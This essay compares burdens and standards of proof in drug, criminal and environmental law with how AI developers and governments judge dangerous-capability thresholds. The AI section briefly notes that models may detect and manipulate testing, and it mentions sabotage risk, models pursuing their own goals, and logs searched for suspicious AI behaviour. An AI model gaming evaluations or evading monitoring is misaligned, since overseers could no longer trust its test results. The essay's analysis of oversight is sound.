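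McGuire and colleagues apply a relative margin to the same trial. Earlier studies had found a risk ratio of 0.36 for warfarin against no treatment, with an upper bound of 0.53. Inverting 0.53 gives a margin of 1.9, but a drug could meet that margin after losing nearly all of warfarin's benefit. The usual practice is to preserve at least half of the benefit on the logarithmic scale, which reduces the margin to the square root of 1.9, or 1.378. Ximelagatran's upper bound was 2.21, well above that margin. FDA reviewers considered the investigators' margin too generous, and the agency refused to approve ximelagatran in 2004, partly because it had damaged some patients' livers.

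## How AI developers and governments now judge dangerous-capability thresholds

Most dangerous-capability thresholds for AI are written descriptions, not numerical limits like the FDA's requirement that the upper end of a drug company's confidence interval be below 1.8. The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean. The AI company Anthropic at first required itself to show that each model was safely below its thresholds, and it kept that rule until its tests could no longer determine whether a model was. Governments have since written their own rules, which differ widely on who has to prove what.

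### What the tests measure

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored by the share the model gets right. Developers also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists such as virologists probe the model and judge how much real help it gives. An *uplift trial* compares novices who attempt a task using the model with novices who have only the internet.

The uplift trial comes closest to measuring what the thresholds describe. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a model's ability to significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons. Since volunteers can't build a weapon, they write a plan for one and experts grade it. When Anthropic ran such a trial for its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the group with only the internet averaged 25% and the group with the model averaged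 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The second average is 2.5 times the first, but combining opposite ends of the two ranges gives ratios from 1.3 to 6.3.

A benchmark with thousands of questions has much less random error, but it measures the danger less directly. A high score in virology shows that a model knows virology, and someone still has to judge how much that knowledge would help a novice in a laboratory.

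There is also a systematic error that favours the developer. A test shows a model's full ability only if the testers draw it out with good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts, which developers call *elicitation*. Poor elicitation makes the reading too low. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody knows how much ability a tester has failed to draw out, whereas a food laboratory can measure how much toxin it fails to extract.

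The model being tested may also add to the error. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Volkswagen's cars did something similar in laboratory emissions tests, though engineers had programmed them to do it.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The policy also included a sixfold guard band in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Tests were meant to give warning while a model was still at least that far below the threshold.

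A sixfold buffer made sense because Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model just outside the buffer would still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold at the next test.

To use the buffer, however, the company had to predict how a model would score with six times the effective compute. In October 2024 Anthropic conceded that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on rough predictions in one domain. It dropped the figure from the policy that month, explaining that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

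A metrologist would have predicted the difficulty, because Anthropic had chosen the guard band without estimating the uncertainty. Dropping a number that nobody could apply was honest, but it left outsiders with no way to tell whether a model was too close to a threshold.

### Treating doubt as a breach

The October 2024 replacement had no number, but it put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states that if the company couldn't do so, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Doubt therefore counted against the regulated party, and the judges were Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer.

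The 2025 version still had something like a guard band for one danger, AI that does AI research. Anthropic would consider the research thresholds safely out of reach as long as a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This was easier to test than the thresholds themselves, one of which was fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. If a result was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

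In May 2025 Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold for weapons assistance, as it had done for every earlier model, though it had not established that the model had passed it. Anthropic therefore activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters for weapons-related requests and stronger security against theft of the model. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic had anticipated a "substantial period" in which models would be neither demonstrably close to a threshold nor clearly below it.

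The strict rule was practical because Anthropic, even without excluding the risk, could release Claude Opus 4 the same day with extra protection. A drug company that can't exclude a risk may lose years of sales. However, Anthropic's filters also block some harmless questions.

The research threshold was harder to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". If a model crossed that threshold, the policy required a written case on how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic maintained that the model was below the threshold, but still met part of this requirement by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage.

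### A strong argument, without a promise to make it

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Version 3 lists what the company plans to do and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations keep the burden of proof on the developer, who "should make a strong argument" that, for instance, small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. But Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if one careful company stopped development while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

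The commitment still applies in two competitive situations. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it promises to require the strong argument and to delay development until it has one. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument too, it promises to match their precautions. Neither promise applies in the more likely case, where rivals are close and their safety work is hard to judge.

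Anthropic still commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, in which it states whether it believes it has crossed each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. The Trust is a body meant to represent the company's public mission. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

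METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the first of these reports, from February, as an outside reader. In May 2026 it found that the report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

The new approach has also changed how the company words its verdicts on weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judges that the model is over the first chemical and biological threshold. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model is below the second, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons. In 2025 the company would have had to treat the model as over the second threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. The 2026 judgement, a best estimate with stated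 uncertainty, is closer to the simple rule.

### An estimate of 1.9 against a limit of 2

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the closest in the field to a numerical limit. The company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance at double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

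Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in mid-July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

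METR then made its own estimate as of October. Its main analysis, which used a score combining many benchmarks, found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This result passes under the simple rule, and also if the developer gets the benefit of the doubt. It fails if the doubt counts against the developer, because the interval extends well above the limit of 2. With the same relative spread, Anthropic would need an estimate below about 1.4 to prove that it was under the limit, and a critic would need one above about 2.5 to prove that it was over.

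Even that range is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR also used the company's progress from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, which may not be the fastest sustained rate that the policy refers to. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the same assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project.

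Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how sure anyone must be that the speed of progress has doubled. It need only be "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so doubt about the cause counts against Anthropic.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, but METR did not test the unreleased models itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Readers have the estimate and the interval but can't check most of the evidence that persuaded the people who made them.

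Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. The day before, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. METR (2026), which examined an early version, also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's two conclusions are compatible because the filing was about where the company is heading rather than a single model.

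Relying on a forecast lets Anthropic decide without waiting for benchmark scores that arrive after the research has sped up. It also makes the decision harder to check, because the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much Anthropic expects them to speed up research.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report covering such models. It also triggers a list of plans, such as logging all critical AI development work and searching the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. A delay is required only in the competitive situations described above. The company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

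### Precaution at OpenAI and alert thresholds at Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which decides.

OpenAI has repeatedly classified models as High without claiming to have shown that they reached that threshold. In July 2025 it classified ChatGPT agent as High for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In both cases OpenAI added the safeguards that go with a High classification and released the model.

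These decisions are cautious, but they are less informative than they look, because a company that says it is treating a model as over the threshold has little reason to publish how close the model really was. Such caution is also easy only at the first level. At the next, the safeguards are far more demanding and may apply before release, so a developer has much more to lose by treating an uncertain result as over the threshold. Anthropic's different handling of its first and second weapons thresholds fits this pattern.

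Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines *critical capability levels*, and the company's testers set an alert threshold below each one. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company studies it more closely and may begin to add safeguards, but this does not count as a finding that the model has reached the critical level. Screening tests for veterinary drugs work in much the same way.

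Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, is one example of the second step. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of hacking tasks, which put it over the alert threshold for cyberattacks. On a newer, harder set of 13 challenges, it completed none from start to finish, and Google concluded that it was below the critical level.

If the tasks are a fair sample, a score of 0 out of 13 puts the upper 95% confidence bound on the model's success rate at 21%. Whether a model that succeeds in one attack out of five is dangerous depends on how often an attacker can try again. If the testers did not draw out the model's full ability, the bound would be higher still. Google also cannot check how often its tests would catch a dangerous model, because no reference model is known to be exactly at the critical level. A veterinary laboratory must make this kind of check for its screening test.

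### Public rules in California and Europe

Legislators have given developers' own tests very different legal weight. The table compares the first version of California's bill SB 1047, the state's later law SB 53, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Rule | Who measures | Who must prove what | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early text (2024) | The developer | The developer must be able to exclude hazardous capabilities | Otherwise, extra duties before and after training |
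| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The developer, by its own published method | The state must prove that the developer broke the law | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | The developer, normally with independent evaluators | The developer must show that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | Otherwise no release; possible fines under the AI Act |

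The early text of SB 1047 was the closest to the FDA's diabetes rule. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to create a weapon that causes mass casualties. In judging whether a model came close, the developer had to allow for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for later modifications. It also had to certify its reasons to a state agency under penalty of perjury.

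That was a guard band stated in words, and it was difficult to apply because the developer would have had to make its first decision before training began, when there was nothing to measure. This meant predicting the abilities of a much larger model, a kind of prediction that Anthropic admitted later that year it couldn't make with confidence. During 2024, legislators replaced the exemption with a requirement that developers take reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

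SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, lets companies set their own thresholds. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains the largest models has to publish a framework explaining how it sets and assesses its thresholds, and has to follow it. Before releasing a new model, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

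The law therefore contains no limit that a model could exceed. A company does not violate it merely by mistakenly reporting that a model is below the company's own threshold. California's attorney general would have to show that the company ignored its own framework or made a materially false or misleading statement, and a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is exempt. The developer thus gets the benefit of the doubt on an honest measurement near the threshold. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

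The EU's code is stricter on this point. Companies that sign it agree to define levels of risk in advance and to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable after including a safety margin. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, the record of similar assessments, improvements in the model after the test, and safeguards that users get around. A statistical confidence interval leaves out these errors. The code gives no figure for the margin, so each company chooses the width of its own guard band.

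Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has to justify a release, but the Commission bears the burden of proving an infringement before it can impose a fine. Without a numerical standard for the margin, it may struggle to show that a developer's margin was too small.

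### The federal order and Anthropic's draft bill

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 gives the decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) rather than the developer. The director judges a model against a classified benchmark. A developer that can't see the benchmark can't train a model to score just below the threshold. But outsiders also can't calculate the test's uncertainty or find out which side gets the benefit of the doubt, so a challenge like Veerpalu's to the growth-hormone limits would be hard to bring.

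The consequences are lighter than the choice of decision-maker suggests, because the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Developers therefore do not need government permission under it to release a model.

Anthropic proposed a different arrangement in a draft bill in October 2026. Under the draft, the government would have to persuade a judge, who would be independent of both the developer and the agency. But the developer would get the benefit of the doubt whenever the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic could not establish whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, for example, so the developer of a similar model would presumably win such a case.

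The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own recommendations. In its policy, the company suggests that outside bodies should decide whether a developer's argument for safety is adequate, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The difference may be partly because a voluntary safeguard is less burdensome for a company than a court order.

Anthropic's chief executive moved closer to that position a month later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and place evaluators inside the companies with access like that of employees. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such limits would require measuring how fast AI is advancing, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is the best public indication so far of how precise that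 measurement would be.

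## Burdens and standards of proof as ways to share out errors

The *burden of proof* determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the *standard of proof* determines how strong the evidence must be to count as conclusive. Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden on the company, which would have lost an inconclusive case about one of its own models. The bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 would put the burden on the government, so the government would lose the same case.

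When the evidence is a measurement, the burden of proof determines which side of the legal limit the guard band goes on, and the standard of proof determines how wide it is for a given instrument.

British and American courts decide most civil suits on the *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning which account is more likely. If a reading is the only evidence, this standard amounts to the simple rule, with no guard band. The burden of proof then matters only if the reading falls exactly on the limit or if nobody has taken a reading.

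### The probability at which to find a breach

In 1968 John Kaplan, an American legal scholar, proposed deriving the standard of proof from how serious each of the two possible errors would be. Ligertwood's *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976) sets out the derivation for criminal trials, and it works the same way for legal limits.

Suppose an authority thinks there is a probability p that someone exceeded a limit. If it finds a breach, it has a probability of 1 − p of being wrong, so the expected cost is 1 − p times the cost of a wrongful finding. If it finds no breach, the expected cost is p times the cost of a missed breach. Finding a breach is the less costly choice when:

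p > 1 / (1 + cost of a missed breach / cost of a wrongful finding)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, the ordinary civil standard. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1/10), which is 10/11 or about 91%. The table converts several ratios of how bad the two errors are into decision limits, assuming a legal limit of 50, a standard uncertainty of 3, and no evidence other than the reading.

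| Relative cost of the errors | Find a breach if its probability exceeds | Decision limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed breach 10 times as bad | 9% | 46.0 |
| Equally bad | 50% | 50.0 |
| Wrongful finding 10 times as bad | 91% | 54.0 |
| Wrongful finding 19 times as bad | 95% | 54.9 |
| Wrongful finding about 740 times as bad | 99.87% | 59.0 |

The ratio between the harm of missing a breach and the harm of wrongly finding one therefore sets both the direction and the width of the guard band. Acting on a 9% probability of a breach is the same as requiring the regulated party to show a 91% probability of compliance.

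The last row, with a ratio of 740 to one, corresponds to the three standard deviations that British laboratories deduct from a driver's blood-alcohol result. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. It seems unlikely that anyone deliberately chose a ratio as high as 740 to one for drink-driving.

Ligertwood objects to letting juries use the formula case by case. During a run of burglaries, a jury might decide that acquitting a burglar would do great harm, and that a conviction would do little harm to an unemployed defendant with a bad record. It could then convict on weak evidence. Criminal courts avoid this by fixing the standard in advance. Australian civil courts are more flexible. Since a 1938 divorce case, they have asked for stronger proof when the allegation is more serious.

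The objection matters less for measurements, because a regulator can decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other for a whole class of cases, before anyone knows who the defendants will be. A bigger problem is that the formula treats all errors of the same kind as equally harmful. Missing a true value of 51 usually does much less harm than missing one of 80, so a regulator should also consider how far over the limit the missed cases are likely to be.

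### Two Supreme Court cases

The standard of proof alone decided the trial that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge thought a 12-year-old boy had probably stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook, but acknowledged the proof might not establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases, so the judge found against the boy and sent him to a training school, where he could have spent six years. The Supreme Court reversed the decision and required proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

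Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed in a separate opinion that cites Kaplan. He reasoned that courts cannot be certain about past events, so they will sometimes convict the innocent and sometimes acquit the guilty, and the standard of proof affects how often each happens. The choice of standard should therefore reflect how bad each error is. In a private suit over money, wrongly favoring the plaintiff is no worse than wrongly favoring the defendant, so a preponderance of the evidence is suitable. In a criminal case, Harlan considered a wrongful conviction "far worse" than a wrongful acquittal.

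In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence for indefinite commitment to a mental hospital, a standard between a preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Frank Addington's mother had asked for his commitment. He conceded that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous. The Court held that a preponderance was too little because he could lose his liberty and should not have to share the risk of error equally with the state. Courts also use the "clear and convincing" standard for deportation and some fraud claims.

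The Court reasoned partly that doctors and relatives would keep observing a patient and could correct a mistaken commitment. It also questioned whether psychiatrists could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was dangerous. The criminal standard suits "specific, knowable facts", such as whether the accused committed an act, while a psychiatric diagnosis depends heavily on interpretation. If the state could never meet the standard, people who needed treatment would go without it.

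It makes sense to check what a measurement can achieve before setting a standard of proof for it, because if the party with the burden can never meet the standard, it always loses, whatever the evidence. Judging whether an AI model is dangerous is more like making a psychiatric diagnosis than reading a breath-test machine.

### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability of guilt

The formula requires the probability that a breach occurred, which a confidence level does not provide. A 95% confidence rule ensures that someone exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of being wrongly found in breach. The probability that someone who fails the test is over the limit also depends on how common breaches are.

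In the running example, a reading of 54.9 proves a breach at 95% confidence. Suppose again that inspectors know from past records that true values cluster around 40 with a standard deviation of 4. Combining the reading with those records gives only a 42% probability that this item is over 50, which is too low even for a civil suit. To reach 95%, the inspectors would need a reading of about 61.8.

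Kaye (1987), in *Apples and Oranges*, criticises a proposal to make courts decide by confidence intervals. Kaye's example is a batch of computer chips that came from one of two machines. Half the chips from the worse machine work, compared with 60% from the better one. A tester who finds 58 working chips in a sample of 100 can reject the worse machine at about 95% confidence. But the better machine is only 3.3 times as likely as the worse one to produce such a sample. If the worse machine makes twice as many batches, the probability that the better one made this batch is about 62%.

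The proposal was to choose a confidence level that made both kinds of error equally likely, on the theory that this would treat plaintiffs and defendants equally. Kaye argues in reply that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm each error does, not on how often a test makes it. If both errors are equally harmful, the court should minimise the total number of errors, which means choosing the more probable account. In the chip example, that rule is wrong 14% of the time, compared with 15% for the 95% rule and 16% for the equal-error rule.

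Those differences are small, and regulators have a decent reason to keep using confidence levels. These don't require regulators to agree on how common breaches are, and they give a lawful driver or factory the same protection however badly others behave. A result at 95% confidence does not make guilt 95% probable, but Kaye observes that even knowledgeable statisticians tend to explain their results this way on the witness stand.

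Some legal scholars object to numerical standards. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, concludes that mathematical methods conflict too much with other values for courts to use them generally. According to *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, courts in practice compare the plausibility of competing accounts, and this works better than mathematical probability. That may well be right for a disputed contract, but it is less persuasive for a decision limit, because a laboratory needs a number to know which results to report.

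### Benzene, food additives and REACH

Regulators also have to decide who bears the burden of proof when they set a limit. In 1978 OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but the evidence about exposures near 10 ppm was thin. OSHA's policy was to presume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the lowest feasible limit.

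The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Four justices held that OSHA had exceeded its power by making industry prove that a safe level existed. Three of them said the agency had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm was "at least more likely than not" to present a significant risk. They noted that Congress had put the burden on industry in some laws on toxic substances, but not in this one.

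The three justices also let OSHA use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, "risking error on the side of overprotection, rather than underprotection". An agency with the burden of proof can therefore recover some of the benefit of the doubt by estimating the risk cautiously. Anyone comparing two regulators needs to look at these assumptions as well as the formal burden.

OSHA might have won by using an industry witness's estimate that it had rejected. The witness estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. If the workforce stayed that size and each person worked for 45 years, that would be up to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000. The justices suggested that a reasonable person might consider a one-in-a-thousand risk of death significant, so OSHA could have argued that one in 2,000 was significant too.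 OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again in 1987, this time with an estimate of the risk.

American food law puts the burden of proof on the company. Since 1958 it has generally treated a new additive as unsafe until the FDA approves its use, and the applicant has to supply data showing a reasonable certainty of no harm. An additive that nobody has studied stays off the market, whereas in the benzene case a lack of studies kept the old limit in place. The law has a large exception for ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe. Companies have often decided for themselves that an ingredient qualified, without notifying the FDA. In those cases the burden of proof means little, because the company judges its own evidence.

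The EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, applies a similar principle to chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it and supply safety data before selling it, and larger quantities require more data. The most worrying substances are put on a special list and need authorisation. To get it, a company has to show either that it adequately controls the risks, or that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists.

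Under REACH, the company has the burden of producing data on a substance, while the state usually has the burden of persuading the decision-maker. Companies don't have to prove every registered substance safe, and authorities that want to restrict one under the separate restriction procedure have to show that its risk is unacceptable. Dividing the burdens this way makes sense when the company can test its product more cheaply than the state can, but it gives the company the benefit of the doubt if the tests are inconclusive.

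### Giving the burden to the party with the facts

Courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to the side that can more easily find out what happened. An American taxpayer who disputes a bill in the tax court generally has to prove the correct figure, because taxpayers know their own finances. A surgeon who leaves an instrument inside a patient may have to show that nobody was careless. BIICL's *Comparative Study on the Implementation of the Industrial Emissions Directive* reports that every legal system it examined accepted some adjustment of the burden in the interests of justice. The reasons included unequal relationships, poor access to evidence and scientific uncertainty.

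The economic case for this practice is that it saves money. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, model a dispute in which both sides know what the evidence would show. Only the side with the burden has a reason to present evidence, and it does so only when the evidence is favourable. The court can therefore minimise the expected cost by giving the claimant the burden if:

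probability of a breach × claimant's cost of proving it < probability of no breach × defendant's cost of disproving it

Suppose one factory in ten is over a limit. If inspectors bear the burden of proof, they pay for proof in one case out of ten, but if factories bear it, they pay in nine out of ten. Inspectors should therefore keep the burden unless proof costs them more than nine times what it costs a factory. If a suspicious preliminary result is three times as likely when a factory is over the limit as when it is under, that result raises the odds of a breach from 1:9 to 1:3. The burden should then shift to the factory if proof costs inspectors more than three times what it costs the factory.

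The model also explains why silence can count against someone. If a company could cheaply prove that it complied and chooses not to, a court can reasonably infer that it didn't comply. Hay and Spier point out that this inference holds whether the standard of proof is 1% or 99%, so the choice of who bears the burden does not logically depend on the choice of standard.

The model fits results near a limit badly, because it assumes that the evidence settles the question. A company that has measured 49 against a limit of 50 may have shared everything it knows and may still be unable to prove compliance. Its silence about the true value then reveals nothing, and moving the burden no longer saves money but only determines who loses.

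The side with better access to the facts may still be unable to find them. Shayna Jack, the Australian swimmer who tested positive for ligandrol, was better placed than anyone to investigate how the drug had entered her body, but she never found the source. When neither side can discover the facts, access is no reason to put the burden of proof on one rather than the other, and the choice has to depend on how much harm each error would do.

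In Hay and Spier's model, the burden of proof doesn't affect how careful people are before a dispute, provided that the law already demands an efficient level of care and the model's other assumptions hold. But Parisi and Frezza (2023) point out in *Burdens of Proof in Establishing Negligence* that the burden can affect both how much care people take and how much they invest in information. A rule that reduces court costs could therefore increase costs elsewhere.

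### Presumptions in the EU Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a new directive on defective products into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by one day.

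An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier through *presumptions*, which a court accepts as true unless the manufacturer rebuts them. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use. The presumption about disclosure follows Hay and Spier's reasoning about silence. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes this presumption as a powerful incentive for manufacturers to cooperate.

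The broadest presumption applies even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence. To rely on it, according to Chambers' *The New Product Liability Directive*, the claimant must face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its link to the damage, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and must show that the defect or link in question is likely. The manufacturer then has to disprove it, and loses if the evidence remains inconclusive.

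The effect of the presumption depends on the standard of proof that national courts normally apply. It adds little if a court already decides by a preponderance of the evidence and reads "likely" as more likely than not. It matters much more in countries such as Germany, where civil judges must be close to certain before they accept a disputed fact.

*Product risks today*, by the law firm Freshfields, calls the presumption "remarkably claimant-friendly". It warns that courts may avoid hearing evidence by declaring a case too difficult to prove, and it reads "likely" as an even lower standard than "probable". The directive's justification, quoted in the National Law Review, is that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person". This answers the complaint about who should explain how a product works, but it is weaker when the product is so complex that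 the manufacturer can't explain the failure either. The presumption then does more than correct for unequal access to information. It also makes the manufacturer bear the risk of that uncertainty, perhaps reasonably, since the manufacturer chose to sell the product.

### The cost of a wrongful restriction

Critics of precautionary rules, which restrict a product or activity before anyone has proved it harmful, object that such rules ignore the loss from restricting something safe. If a regulator gives that loss no weight, the threshold in Kaplan's formula falls to zero, and any possibility of harm justifies a restriction. OSHA's cancer policy came close to this, because only feasibility limited how strict the agency would be. Four of the justices in the benzene case observed that the policy made it irrelevant whether there was any evidence of a leukaemia risk at 10 ppm.

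OSHA had also banned skin contact with liquids containing benzene, without knowing how much benzene the skin absorbs. Tyre makers protested that workers couldn't wear gloves for some operations and that no one sold solvents entirely free of benzene. Justice Lewis Powell would have required OSHA to show that the costs of its rules bore a reasonable relationship to the benefits. Restrictions can also harm people's health. Under the FDA's diabetes rule, patients waited years for alogliptin because its maker had recorded too few heart attacks and strokes to rule out a risk.

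Defenders of precaution can reply that a low threshold need not be zero. If wrongly allowing a substance is 99 times as bad as wrongly restricting it, a restriction is justified under the formula when the probability of harm exceeds 1%. A large ratio is plausible for cancer, since a regulator can lift a mistaken restriction but can't undo a death. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Addington*, accepting a lower standard of proof partly because doctors could correct a mistaken commitment.

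Requiring proof of harm can also leave people exposed simply because nobody has done the research. After the benzene decision, OSHA considered whether to lower the limits on dust in cottonseed oil mills. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, all the medical experts thought the dust was more than a nuisance and recommended medical surveillance of the workers, partly to collect better evidence. But in 1985 OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits would substantially reduce.

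The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Powell's view in 1981, when it upheld OSHA's cotton dust standard even though the agency had not weighed the standard's costs against its benefits. OSHA still had to establish a significant risk first, but it could then reduce that risk as far as was feasible.

The objection defeats a threshold of zero but not a low one. Regulators who make companies prove safety should therefore be able to say roughly how much worse they consider a missed danger than a mistaken restriction. They should also ask who would produce the evidence to correct a mistake. The maker of a new drug has a reason to pay for another trial, but if many firms sell a restricted old chemical, each may prefer to let a competitor pay for the study.

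## Split samples and the right to a retest

A second measurement is usually the cheapest new evidence when someone disputes a result near a limit. Anti-doping, traffic and food rules all provide for one in some cases, but they differ on which laboratory does the work, whether it tests the original material, and what happens if the two results disagree.

### Errors a retest can and can't correct

Random error changes from one test to the next, so averaging two results reduces it. If each reading has a standard uncertainty of 3, the average of two independent readings has a standard uncertainty of about 2.1. A retest can also reveal that a laboratory swapped two samples or contaminated one, if the analyst uses a separately sealed container. Testing the same vial again would repeat any mistake made when filling it.

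A retest doesn't reveal a bias that affects both tests. Suppose the limit is 50 and a laboratory's instrument reads 3 too high. An item at exactly 50 then has an 84% chance of reading over the limit on one test and a 71% chance on two in a row. Without the bias, the chance of two such readings would be 25%. The retest may even do harm, because two matching results make people more confident in a wrong answer.

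A retest also cannot correct the limit itself. The skier Andrus Veerpalu's second sample confirmed that his growth-hormone ratios were over WADA's limits, but he still won his appeal because nobody had shown that the limits were right.

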